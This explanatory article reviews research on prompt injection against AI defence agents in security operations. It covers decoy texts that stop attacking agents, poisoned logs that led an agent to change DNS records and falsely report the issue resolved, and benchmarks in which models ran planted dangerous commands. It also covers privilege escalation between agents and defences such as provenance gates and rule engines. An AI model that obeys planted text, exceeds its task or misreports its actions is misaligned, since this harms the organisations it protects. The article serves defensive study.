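Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes the experiment, which used a simulated AWS account with about 300 resources and enough deliberate misconfigurations to open ten attack paths. Five models each started with the access keys of a low-privileged user. Their instructions were to act as hired testers, explore everything, do as much as possible without destroying anything, and stay hidden where they could. The experiment compared runs in an account without decoys with runs in an identical account that had a decoy entry containing the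 text in the service that stores passwords and keys.

Tracebit had to search for wording that worked. An agent has usually read tens of thousands of tokens before it finds the decoy, and a short passage that provokes a refusal in an empty chat often has no effect after that much text. Text about dangerous biology worked best on the two American models, and text in Chinese about politically sensitive subjects worked best on the three Chinese ones. Tracebit mostly avoided text about hacking, since an agent that has reached the decoy is evidently willing to hack.

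The table gives the results across 152 runs.

| Outcome | Without decoy | With decoy and text |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack path completed | 91% | 15% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed an attack path still fell from 80% to 22%. The agents that got furthest in the account without the decoy explored the most, which made them more likely to open the decoy when it was present.

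The effect is far too large to be chance, although the figures for single models are less certain. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and a model with no successes in 15 runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 22%. The runs without the text also had no decoy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. In a later Tracebit test, agents attacked an account with ordinary decoys and still reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs, which suggests that the text caused most of the effect in July.

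Tracebit's software sends an alert when anyone reads the decoy, so the SOC gets the warning an ordinary decoy would give even if the text has no effect on the model. Every run that completed an attack path triggered an alert at some point. The SOC still has to respond when the text stops the model, because the model's refusal does not cancel the stolen access keys. The attacker can restart the agent with an instruction to avoid the decoy, or continue by hand.

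Tracebit sells decoys and has added the text to its product as an option, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* notes that nobody has yet measured the effect on models stripped of their safety training, which are an obvious choice for a criminal. Tracebit also did not test OpenAI's models, and Claude Fable 5's safeguards prevented it from taking part.

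The three Chinese models ran through Chinese providers, and at least some of the refusals may have come from the providers' filters rather than the models. An attacker running a downloaded copy privately would not have those filters. The text can also stop a company's own AI agents, including the defence agent, if they read the decoy, so Tracebit suggests choosing text that affects models the company does not use.

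### Agents that expect a trap

Attackers can adapt to any kind of decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that correctly identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions described their typical signs, and in 19% when they did not. It also notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted text. Tracebit itself warns that AI can compare large amounts of data to find decoys that do not fit their surroundings, such as a password that nobody has used for six months.

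But suspicion also hinders the attacker. In an earlier Tracebit test, merely telling an agent that it might meet deception reduced full compromise from 20% of runs to 3%, according to Tracebit's knowledge base. Defenders do not write the agent's instructions, but they can leave a document for it to find. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) described a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some treated the report as true and left open targets alone.

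The October study tested nine such tricks on seven models in 773 runs. The tricks included encrypted files that take a long time to crack and a recovery service that responds very slowly. After five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of 71 runs with ordinary decoys, but in none of 70 runs with all nine tricks together. This result matters most for stopping an intruder in time, since a SOC with automated containment needs only a few minutes.

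Despite the tricks, agents reached an objective within the two hours in 13 of the 70 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in eight of its ten runs. Its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of 9, although part of that time may have come after it had reached an objective. Tracebit finds more capable models harder to deceive and expects its research to enter their training data soon.

Tracebit does not describe anyone responding to the alerts in these runs, so the results show how far agents get when defenders detect them but do nothing. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill, but they would measure how quickly attackers and defenders act in the same network.

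## The defence agent as a route to higher privileges

An intruder who moves through a network one account at a time can fail at any step, and each failure may raise an alert. A defence agent with administrator rights offers a shortcut, because it already has the access the intruder wants and reads records that outsiders can write to. If text planted in those records leads the agent to use its rights, the intruder can get an administrator's action carried out without an administrator's password.

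Tenet demonstrated this route at DEF CON with an attack that required no account at the target company. It planted text imitating a security scanner's finding in a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocked. The AI agent that read the text in the log could also change the company's Cloudflare settings. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent altered the company's DNS records to fix the supposed problem, which would let the attacker redirect the company's web and email traffic. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

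Tenet, which sells protection against hijacked agents, reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. In the demonstration, an employee had to ask the agent to review the log. In a SOC, the attack may not require anyone to do this, since some triage agents start whenever an alert arrives.

### A compiler with two masters

The confused deputy got its name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells the "nearly true story" of a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept statistics in a protected folder, so the operating system allowed it to write there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save a debugging report, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked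 the compiler's rights instead and let it write the report over the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics on the company's authority and reports on the user's, but had no way to tell the operating system which of the two it was using. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the case to four conditions. A user U lacks a right, a deputy D has it, U sends D a request, and D exercises the right as a consequence. If (o, r) stands for the right r over an object o, the first two conditions are:

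(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

These two are true in any organisation where some accounts have more rights than others, so a defence has to prevent the fourth.

Hardy's company first let the compiler declare which of two authorities it was using, but some applications needed more than two. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

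This remedy is harder to apply to a defence agent. The agent has to act on targets named in the attacker's traces, such as the address an attack came from, but its authority to block that address comes from the SOC. The target's name and the authority therefore come from different parties even when the agent works correctly. David C passes on a simpler rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Taken literally, the rule would give an agent that reads web logs the rights of an anonymous visitor, so the agent could not isolate anything.

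### Why the request looks authorised

Ordinary access control checks which account is making a request and whether that account has permission. The DNS change passes both checks because the agent requests it with its own valid credential.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between agents and Hardy's compiler. A model's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance. The authority behind that decision may pass through several people and programs. And the attacker's request arrives as content, in an email or a tool's output, instead of as an explicit command. This last difference makes an investigation harder. Hardy's colleagues could in principle have found the command that named the billing file, but the record of the DNS change would show only that the agent's account made it, and the cause would be one sentence among everything the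 agent had read.

In an attack graph, planted text adds an edge from outside the network directly to the agent's account. An attacker can follow it without any failed logins or malicious files. Tenet's researchers point out that endpoint defences treat the agent's actions as authorised. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* (2026), which reports on a survey of agents in IT operations, similarly says that attacks through tickets and logs "look like normal incident response that happens to go wrong".

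*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and one from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed. A format check can reject a malformed account number, but not a correctly formed one supplied by an attacker. A defence agent that relies on these defaults could have permission to isolate machines without any check on whether it may isolate a particular machine at that moment.

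At first the attacker can use the agent's rights only through the agent and still cannot log in. A single action by the agent can give the attacker lasting access, such as granting administrator rights to an account the attacker controls or running a program the attacker supplied. David C therefore advises organisations to assume the damage could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

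### Thirty-two planted texts in cloud logs

Shah measured how often agents that debug systems on Amazon's cloud take such actions. The benchmark, LogJack, consists of 32 attack texts and 10 harmless controls, placed in realistic logs, error reports and similar records. The attack texts included instructions to give an account more rights, copy private data or install the attacker's program. Some were openly presented as system overrides, and others imitated a company's own repair instructions.

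In April 2026, Shah tested eight models under three sets of instructions. Under each set, every model received each attack text five times, for a total of 160 trials per model. One set said the agent could investigate and fix problems, another told it to report its findings without carrying out fixes, and the third told it to carry out any fix directly. The setup appeared to let the agents run commands, but Shah's software intercepted them, so nothing happened to the cloud systems.

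The table shows results under the "can fix" instructions, except where a column says otherwise.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the injection | Ran the planted command when told not to fix | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 2% |
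| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024 and the two Claude models from early 2026, so age explains some of the spread. The text's wording also mattered. GPT-4o resisted a text announcing a system override in all five trials but followed one citing an invented company procedure in all five. Devstral's output justified running a planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution.

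Noticing an injection did not reliably prevent harm. Sonnet noticed the injection in 71.9% of trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted texts probably provoked them. Gemini once recognised a text as suspicious, removed the address the planted command would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

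The harmless logs contained ordinary errors, and some described past incidents with the repairs already completed. Llama ran a dangerous command in 44% of trials with these logs and Opus in 18%, slightly above its 15.6% on the attack texts. Some models evidently repeat a repair because they read a description of it. An agent that does this could cause an outage after reading an old incident report, with no attacker involved. The rates are rough because Shah's software identified dangerous commands by matching simple patterns, and a few of the flagged commands may have been sensible repairs.

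Telling the agent not to carry out fixes reduced how often it ran the planted command to at most 1.9% of trials for every model except Llama, which still ran it in 30%. The instruction also stopped agents from running dangerous commands when the logs were harmless. But a SOC cannot give this instruction to an agent whose job includes containment, and the instruction is only another sentence in the same prompt as the attacker's text.

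Shah wrote the attack texts by hand and never revised them after a refusal. This may explain why Sonnet 4.6 ran the planted command in none of 160 trials, while Tenet reports success nine times out of ten against the same model. Tenet says it had an AI agent devise an attack against a second agent, using the second agent's refusals to find wording it would accept. The two tests also used different software around the model, and Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command. Even so, a score of 0% against fixed texts is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who can keep rewording them. However, Shah's agents could issue any command, which many agents in actual use cannot.

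### Filters that missed the same text inside a log

Cloud companies sell filters that scan a model's input for prompt injection. Shah ran the 32 attack texts through several. Microsoft's filter caught one, the text that announced a system override, and Google's caught none. An open-source filter also caught one, but it flagged a harmless control too. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results, so it never scanned the logs.

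When Shah presented the same texts without the surrounding log, all the filters that could be tested this way recognised them. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made a planted command look like normal operational text. Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that such bypasses were outside the scope of its reward programme. Checks on the commands the agents issued did somewhat better, because a dangerous command is recognisable even when the surrounding log makes it look innocent.

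Software can also clean telemetry based on its structure rather than by searching for suspicious phrases. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which misleading telemetry led IT agents to compromise their own systems. In that study, this kind of cleaning blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. Fields that have to contain free text, such as error messages, are harder to clean.

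### Newer models, from 2% to 100%

Later models resist prompt injection much better on some tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures that are apparently Anthropic's own. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with up to 15. With up to 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

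If each independent attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after roughly 350 attempts, and writing 350 lines into a web server's log takes seconds.

Opus 5 did far worse in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (October 2026). Role-spoofing attacks succeeded in 100% of tests against Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and in 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most resistant of the six models. These attacks exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, for example by making planted text look like a request from the user. The tasks were simple, and most of the planted requests were probably less alarming than an order to hand over administrator rights. But the results show that a 2% rate on one set of attacks does not carry over to another.

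*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from the same month, falls between the two. Across 19 models, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs, with 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku resisted better than most, but the share of its real work that it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who fails to take over a defence agent may therefore still keep it from finishing some of its work.

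For a SOC, the choice between cheap and expensive models matters more than the choice of company, because running an expensive model on thousands of alerts a day is costly. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models and reports that the 12 low-cost ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagships. Some flagships also had high rates.

### Agents that plan before they read

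Some agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, while others write a complete plan before they have read any planted text. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs in GrantBox, a test environment with 122 real tools, including ones for cloud systems, databases, files and email. The study combined 100 ordinary requests with malicious ones, each presented with a plausible reason, and ran 500 attacks against each combination of model and design.

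| Model | Attack success, step by step | Attack success, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped three of the models, probably because the plan reminded them of the original task, but nearly four in five attacks still succeeded. The agents had no defences beyond the models' own training, and none of the models is newer than 2025, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what a well-protected SOC should expect.

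The attacks that looked least harmful, such as corrupting a list of tasks, usually worked best. Attempts to destroy data or disrupt infrastructure more often led the agents to ask for confirmation, particularly when the agents had a plan. A request to close an alert would also look harmless, which suggests that an attacker may find it easier to change a defence agent's verdict than to obtain administrator rights.

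Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to misuse because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish this, and Mellafe Zuvic's larger sweep suggests the opposite.

Planning first is difficult for a defence agent because it often cannot know what records it needs until it has read the first ones. Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can change the details that the agent fills in from what it reads. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, a defence that settles the order of an agent's actions before the agent reads outside text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the identity number in a recent message. An attacker had added a different number to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access while following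 the plan exactly. A SOC agent would be exposed in the same way if it planned to read an alert and block the address it names, and an attacker could write that address.

### Rules that follow the information

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by an agent as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. This is broader than the usual definition because an agent can escalate without gaining a new right, by using one it already has for the wrong purpose. It covers an administrator's agent that changes DNS records in response to a suggestion in a browser name.

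They identify five ways for an attacker to cause this:

- A malicious user gives the agent instructions directly.
- Planted text arrives in the result of a tool, such as a log search.
- Planted text sits in a collection that the agent consults, such as notes on past incidents.
- Another agent sends a message that asks for the action.
- An unverified agent from an outside supplier misuses its own tools.

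Nobody knows the minimum set T in advance, so software cannot compare each action with it. Ji and colleagues instead built SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, a method in which individual programs cannot override central rules. Every tool has labels for whether it acts locally, externally or on physical objects, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effects are, and how private and trustworthy its results are. Agents and databases also have trust labels.

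During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has gone. Suppose a user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message, and the message contains an instruction for a settings agent to uninstall a program. The graph would show a path from the message through both agents to the uninstall tool. One rule blocks any path from unverified external information to a write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity. SEAgent refuses the call regardless of the model's stated reason, because no model takes part in the decision.

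On AgentDojo, a standard test of injection through tool results, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0% with SEAgent. In another test, attacks that planted text in a reference collection succeeded in up to 80% of cases without SEAgent and 0% with it. The rule checks took a few milliseconds. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of those that used one or two tools and 5.13% of those that used three or more.

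The 0% result is less surprising given that the rules forbid the paths the benchmark attacks need. It also depends on correct labels, which a language model drafted and people checked. A SOC would have trouble choosing a label for its log search. If it labels the search as a source of unverified external information, the rule stops the defence agent from isolating any machine after reading a log. If it labels the search as local because the company owns the SIEM, the rule won't cover text that an outsider planted there.

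The few false alarms in the test occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but also the protection against text that anyone can add to an article. Their rules track sources only by whole tool, so they cannot distinguish a time written by the server from a name written by the attacker in the same log entry.

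### When one agent asks another

An agent with few rights can also get a more privileged agent to act for it. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a household system in which one agent searched the web and another could open the front door. The search agent came from an outside supplier and had hidden instructions to ask the other agents to unlock the door, which the lock agent did. The search agent never had access to the lock, so its own permissions would have looked harmless in an audit. Text planted on a web page could make an uncompromised search agent send the same request.

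*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives training as one reason an agent may follow another agent's instructions without checking its authority. Models generally do not learn to question a user's authority, and a message from another agent can arrive where a user's request would. In some systems, an agent can also get around its own limits by creating a new agent with the rights it lacks and giving that agent the forbidden task.

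If a SOC lets a triage agent only read and gives containment tools to a second agent, the triage agent's conclusions may still reach the one that can act. Shah writes that an agent limited to reading logs cannot be exploited for privilege escalation, which is true of an agent on its own. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, an attacker planted a fake error report in Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the report and repeated the attacker's proposed repair as its finding. A coding agent acted on the finding and ran the attacker's program.

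The second agent in such a chain has less reason than the first to distrust the injected text. Seer received the text as an outsider's error report, but the coding agent received it as Seer's analysis. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar path in which a user asks one agent to summarise invoices. That agent reads a planted payment request and passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that it was only permitted to read. The payment service then receives a valid credential from an agent that is allowed to make payments, and has no way to detect that the user never asked for one.

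People can make the same mistake as the second agent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that false evidence may carry authority with an analyst because it comes from a system whose other reports have been reliable. An analyst who approves a response based on such a report adds human authority to it.

Shutting down the first compromised agent may not end the attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervising agent has stopped. A SOC that disables a compromised triage agent would also need to find every agent it had given work to and decide which of their actions to reverse.

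Attackers have already tried to use other people's agents without planting text for them to read. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the compromise of Nx, a package for software developers, in August 2025. The malware looked for AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on each victim's machine and tried to make them help search for sensitive files. The agents were unmodified. An intruder who reaches a machine running a defence agent could try the same thing, and that agent might have rights over every other machine in the network.

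## Limits built around the defence agent

Planted text can lead a defence agent to misuse its access rights, and no filter or training method has reliably prevented this. Some designers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model. Between the model and its tools, they put ordinary software that allows or blocks each of the model's requests.

### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

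Researchers often test a defence against prompt injection with a fixed list of attack texts, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep rewriting the text until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted in this way. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

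Every common type of defence failed. Two defences change the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four detectors that scan for planted text, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

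The testers could see how the model responded to each attempt and, when testing detectors, how high the detector scored the text for suspicion. An intruder who plants text in a company's log usually sees neither. But an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on it, and keeping a defence secret may not help much. Attacks on one of the 12 defences succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

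Models have improved since then, and so have automated attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) allowed AI agents up to 320 injection attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 scenarios, three older Gemini models in 1 to 10, and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) in 1 each. Google's defences outside the model were off, so its customers should be better protected than these figures suggest.

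The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's ability. With 150 attempts per scenario, the three older Gemini models never got past Argon, but Argon got past a copy of itself in 13 scenarios. The planted texts asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure, and a model might resist a dangerous request more firmly. That would probably do little to protect a SOC, because closing an alert also looks harmless. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should perhaps not rely on model training alone.

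*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) suggests putting defences outside the model. It describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets under nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a check on outgoing responses, written in ordinary program code, let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. However, recognising a leaked secret is easier than judging whether to isolate a server, because programmers can specify in advance exactly what the code must not let out.

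### Putting the decision outside the model

Security engineers have used the term "reference monitor" since the 1970s for a mechanism that checks requests before they take effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies its three classic requirements to AI agents. The monitor must check every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. A second language model makes a poor monitor because nobody can verify it in this sense and planted text may deceive it too.

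Narisetty and colleagues combine this with an equally old rule that a program which has read untrusted data may no longer authorise actions that require trust. Like the rule David C passes on, it would stop a defence agent from containing any attack if applied strictly. A more selective design can let the agent read hostile text and still act, provided the details of the action come from a safer source.

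### A source for every value

Nguyen calls this approach provenance-bound gating. Every argument the model fills in for a privileged action, such as the address to block, has to come from a trusted field that a parser has extracted and labelled with its origin. The model's free-text reasoning does not count as a source, because text from a log may have influenced it.

Suppose an attacker tries to break into a website and plants the address of the company's network gateway in the browser name. Such a gate could work as follows:

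1. The web server writes a log record. It takes the visitor's address from the network connection and copies the browser name from the visitor's request.
2. A parser splits the record into fields and labels the address as written by the server and the browser name as written by the visitor.
3. The model reads the record and asks to block the gateway.
4. The gate, which contains no language model, looks for the gateway's address among the fields that the server wrote.
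5. It finds the address only in the browser name and refuses the request, whatever reason the model gave.

If the model had output a request to block the attacker's real address, the gate would have found that address in the server's field and allowed the request.

With the full defence, successful hijacks in Nguyen's test fell from three of eight to none. That result is weak evidence on its own, because zero out of eight is compatible with a true hijack rate of up to about 37%. The better reason for confidence is that the gate's decision does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

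The gate can still approve a harmful action if a trusted field contains a misleading value. When a proxy passes visitors' requests to a web server, the server may record the proxy's address for every visit. Because the server wrote that address itself, the gate would allow the agent to block it, which would cut off all visitors. The gate also would not have protected the 18 accounts that Enriquez caused Microsoft's software to disable, since the evidence against each of them was genuine.

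Someone also has to label the data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed, and they expect real deployments to fail there. In one design, unlabelled data counts as trusted.

### Agent-Lock

Addington's Agent-Lock checks the whole request as well as the origin of its evidence. The agent cannot issue a command and must instead fill in a form with the type of action, the target, a justification, a risk level, the supporting evidence and a way to undo the action. The form identifies the source of each piece of evidence and the log record that contains it.

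A rule engine then returns "allow", "block" or "escalate", which refers the request to a person. It checks registers that the organisation already keeps, such as lists of its machines and accounts, its maintenance schedule and its approved changes. For example, if the agent asks to stop a program that is overloading a server, the engine can find that a backup is due at that hour. The same request always gets the same result if the rules and registers haven't changed.

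Some actions are harmless on their own but harmful together. Agent-Lock therefore gives the agent a budget of disruptive actions for each machine or account over a given period, and escalates if the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. It is also meant to block any sequence that would cut off the SOC's monitoring or the servers that verify identities. Budgets would help against an attacker who provokes mass containment. But an attacker could also use up the budget with a staged incident, so that the next real containment has to wait for a person.

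Agent-Lock updates its trust in each source of evidence from experience. If τ is the current trust, between 0 and 1, and η is the learning rate, the new value is:

τ′ = (1 − η)τ + η if the evidence proved good, and τ′ = (1 − η)τ if it proved bad

With η at 0.1, a source that starts at 0.5 reaches about 0.83 after ten good results, and one bad result then lowers it to about 0.74. An attacker who controls a source could therefore supply accurate records for a while before inserting the false record that the attack depends on.

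Addington tested the design on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. Twenty were clear threats and 15 were unusual but harmless. The other 15 were adversarial, with ten prompt injections and five forged logs that implicated the company's own machines. The table compares GPT-4 without restrictions, GPT-4 with only the form, and Agent-Lock.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Form only | Agent-Lock |
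|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a clear threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Destructive or incorrect action, harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Destructive or incorrect action, adversarial cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the rules, and the form helped little on its own. The rules lowered the share of valid responses by four percentage points and added an average delay of 54 milliseconds. But with only 15 adversarial cases, an observed rate of 0% is consistent with a true rate of up to about 22%, and the injections were fixed texts of the kind that made earlier defences look stronger than they were.

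When Addington switched off the check on the source of evidence, eight of the ten injections succeeded, compared with none when it was on. This supports the emphasis on provenance but is hard to reconcile with the table. Eight successes would be more than half of the 15 adversarial cases, yet GPT-4 without any restrictions failed in only 22%. Addington does not explain the difference.

The experiments covered only the check on each individual request, not the earlier cleaning of logs or the budgets and other limits on sequences of actions.

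### What the Tier-0 guarantee depends on

Addington also gives a proof that, under stated assumptions, no disruptive action by the agent can reach a Tier-0 asset. It follows from one rule, in which D is the set of disruptive actions and T₀ the set of machines that the asset register lists as Tier-0:

block action a if a ∈ D and target(a) ∈ T₀

Because the rule does not refer to the contents of any log, planted text can change what the model requests but not how the rule engine decides a given request. Addington claims this guarantee only for an attacker who manipulates one log record at a time, but the same reasoning would cover many records as long as the attacker cannot alter the register or the rule engine.

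The guarantee therefore depends on the register being accurate. A machine missing from the register counts as Tier-0, which is a sensible precaution, but it does not protect a machine whose entry is wrong. If a company records a test server as unimportant and later starts using it to verify logins without updating the entry, the engine will let the agent shut it down.

A request can also point to the wrong machine even when the register describes every machine correctly. Addington's example form identifies its target by network address, and addresses can pass from one machine to another. The prototype updates its register hourly and may keep a stored copy for another 60 minutes, so its information can be nearly two hours old. If a replacement login server takes over an address that the register still assigns to a laptop, the engine will process a request to isolate that server as a request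 to isolate a laptop.

The list of disruptive actions is also incomplete. The paper's sample rule covers only isolating a machine and shutting it down, but blocking a server's address at every firewall can have much the same effect. A block of this kind disabled the gateway in Nguyen's test. Agent-Lock's rule about keeping essential servers reachable should catch that case, but that rule has not been tested.

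The precaution for unknown machines also has a drawback. If an intruder connected their own laptop to the network, the register would not list it, so Agent-Lock would treat it as Tier-0 and would not isolate it.

The evidence check in the sample code also has a weakness. The engine looks up the trust level assigned to the named source, but the model supplies that name, so a deceived model could attribute a claim from a browser name to the EDR software. It would be safer for the engine to read the source from the cited log record, as Nguyen's approach requires for the target.

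### A fixed menu of actions

In *Stable Agentic Control*, Prinos, Brush and colleagues (2026) restrict the agent to a fixed menu of settings. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration tests. Their agent strengthens a network's protective settings instead of containing an intruder. For example, it might require a second proof of identity. The model calls ordinary programs for all risk calculations, then picks a setting from the menu. The software ignores any choice that is not on the menu.

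The programs measure risk on an attack graph. For each path an attacker could take, they multiply the chances of getting past every step and then multiply the result by the value of the most valuable step on the path. The network's score S is the highest result for any path:

S = max over paths [ Π(1 − block) × highest payoff ]

If the defences stop half of all attempts at one step, a fifth at the next and none at the last, an attacker gets through 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 1). Multiplying this by the path's highest payoff, 0.9, gives the path a score of 0.36.

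Prinos and colleagues proved, using proof-checking software, that the defender's choices never increase the combined measure of risk and uncertainty, and that an attacker's new moves can increase it only by a limited amount. The proof holds for any model that chooses from the menu. It assumes that neither side undoes an action, which would be a serious restriction in containment, where defenders also have to release machines that were wrongly isolated.

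"Stable" is a weaker claim than it may seem. On graphs from 282 real penetration tests, the average score fell from 0.51 to 0.41 when no attacker responded. When a simulated attacker added new routes, the score settled at about 0.85, far worse than at the start. The researchers checked that no single rise exceeded their limit of 1.0, but the score only runs from 0 to 1, so no rise could have exceeded that limit.

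In a second experiment, on one test network, the results still depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a score of 0.34 in all 40 runs, where lower is better, compared with 0.84 for a simple program that always took the best immediate step. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet in 19 runs but got stuck at 0.85 to 0.90 in the other 21, because it did not look again after the attacker had opened new routes. Neither model chose anything outside the menu, so Haiku's poor choices were all within the rules. It made them even though no planted text was used to mislead it.

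### Planning before reading

CaMeL, the design that Ji and colleagues defeated with a false identity number, separates planning from untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from outside text. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records before calling a tool.

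An agent completes fewer tasks with this design, and each one is more expensive. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from CaMeL's developers showing that the protected agent solved 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The developers also showed that information can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker deliberately triggers an error.

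CaMeL suits SOC tasks with predictable steps, such as checking a reported email against a list of known phishing sites. It is harder to use when untrusted text has to determine the next step, which Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for such designs. Their example is an assistant that reads an email and adds any meeting it finds to a calendar. In most containment tasks, the next step also depends on untrusted text. The usual answer is to ask a person to approve the action, but the attacker can deceive that person too, and repeated requests wear them out.

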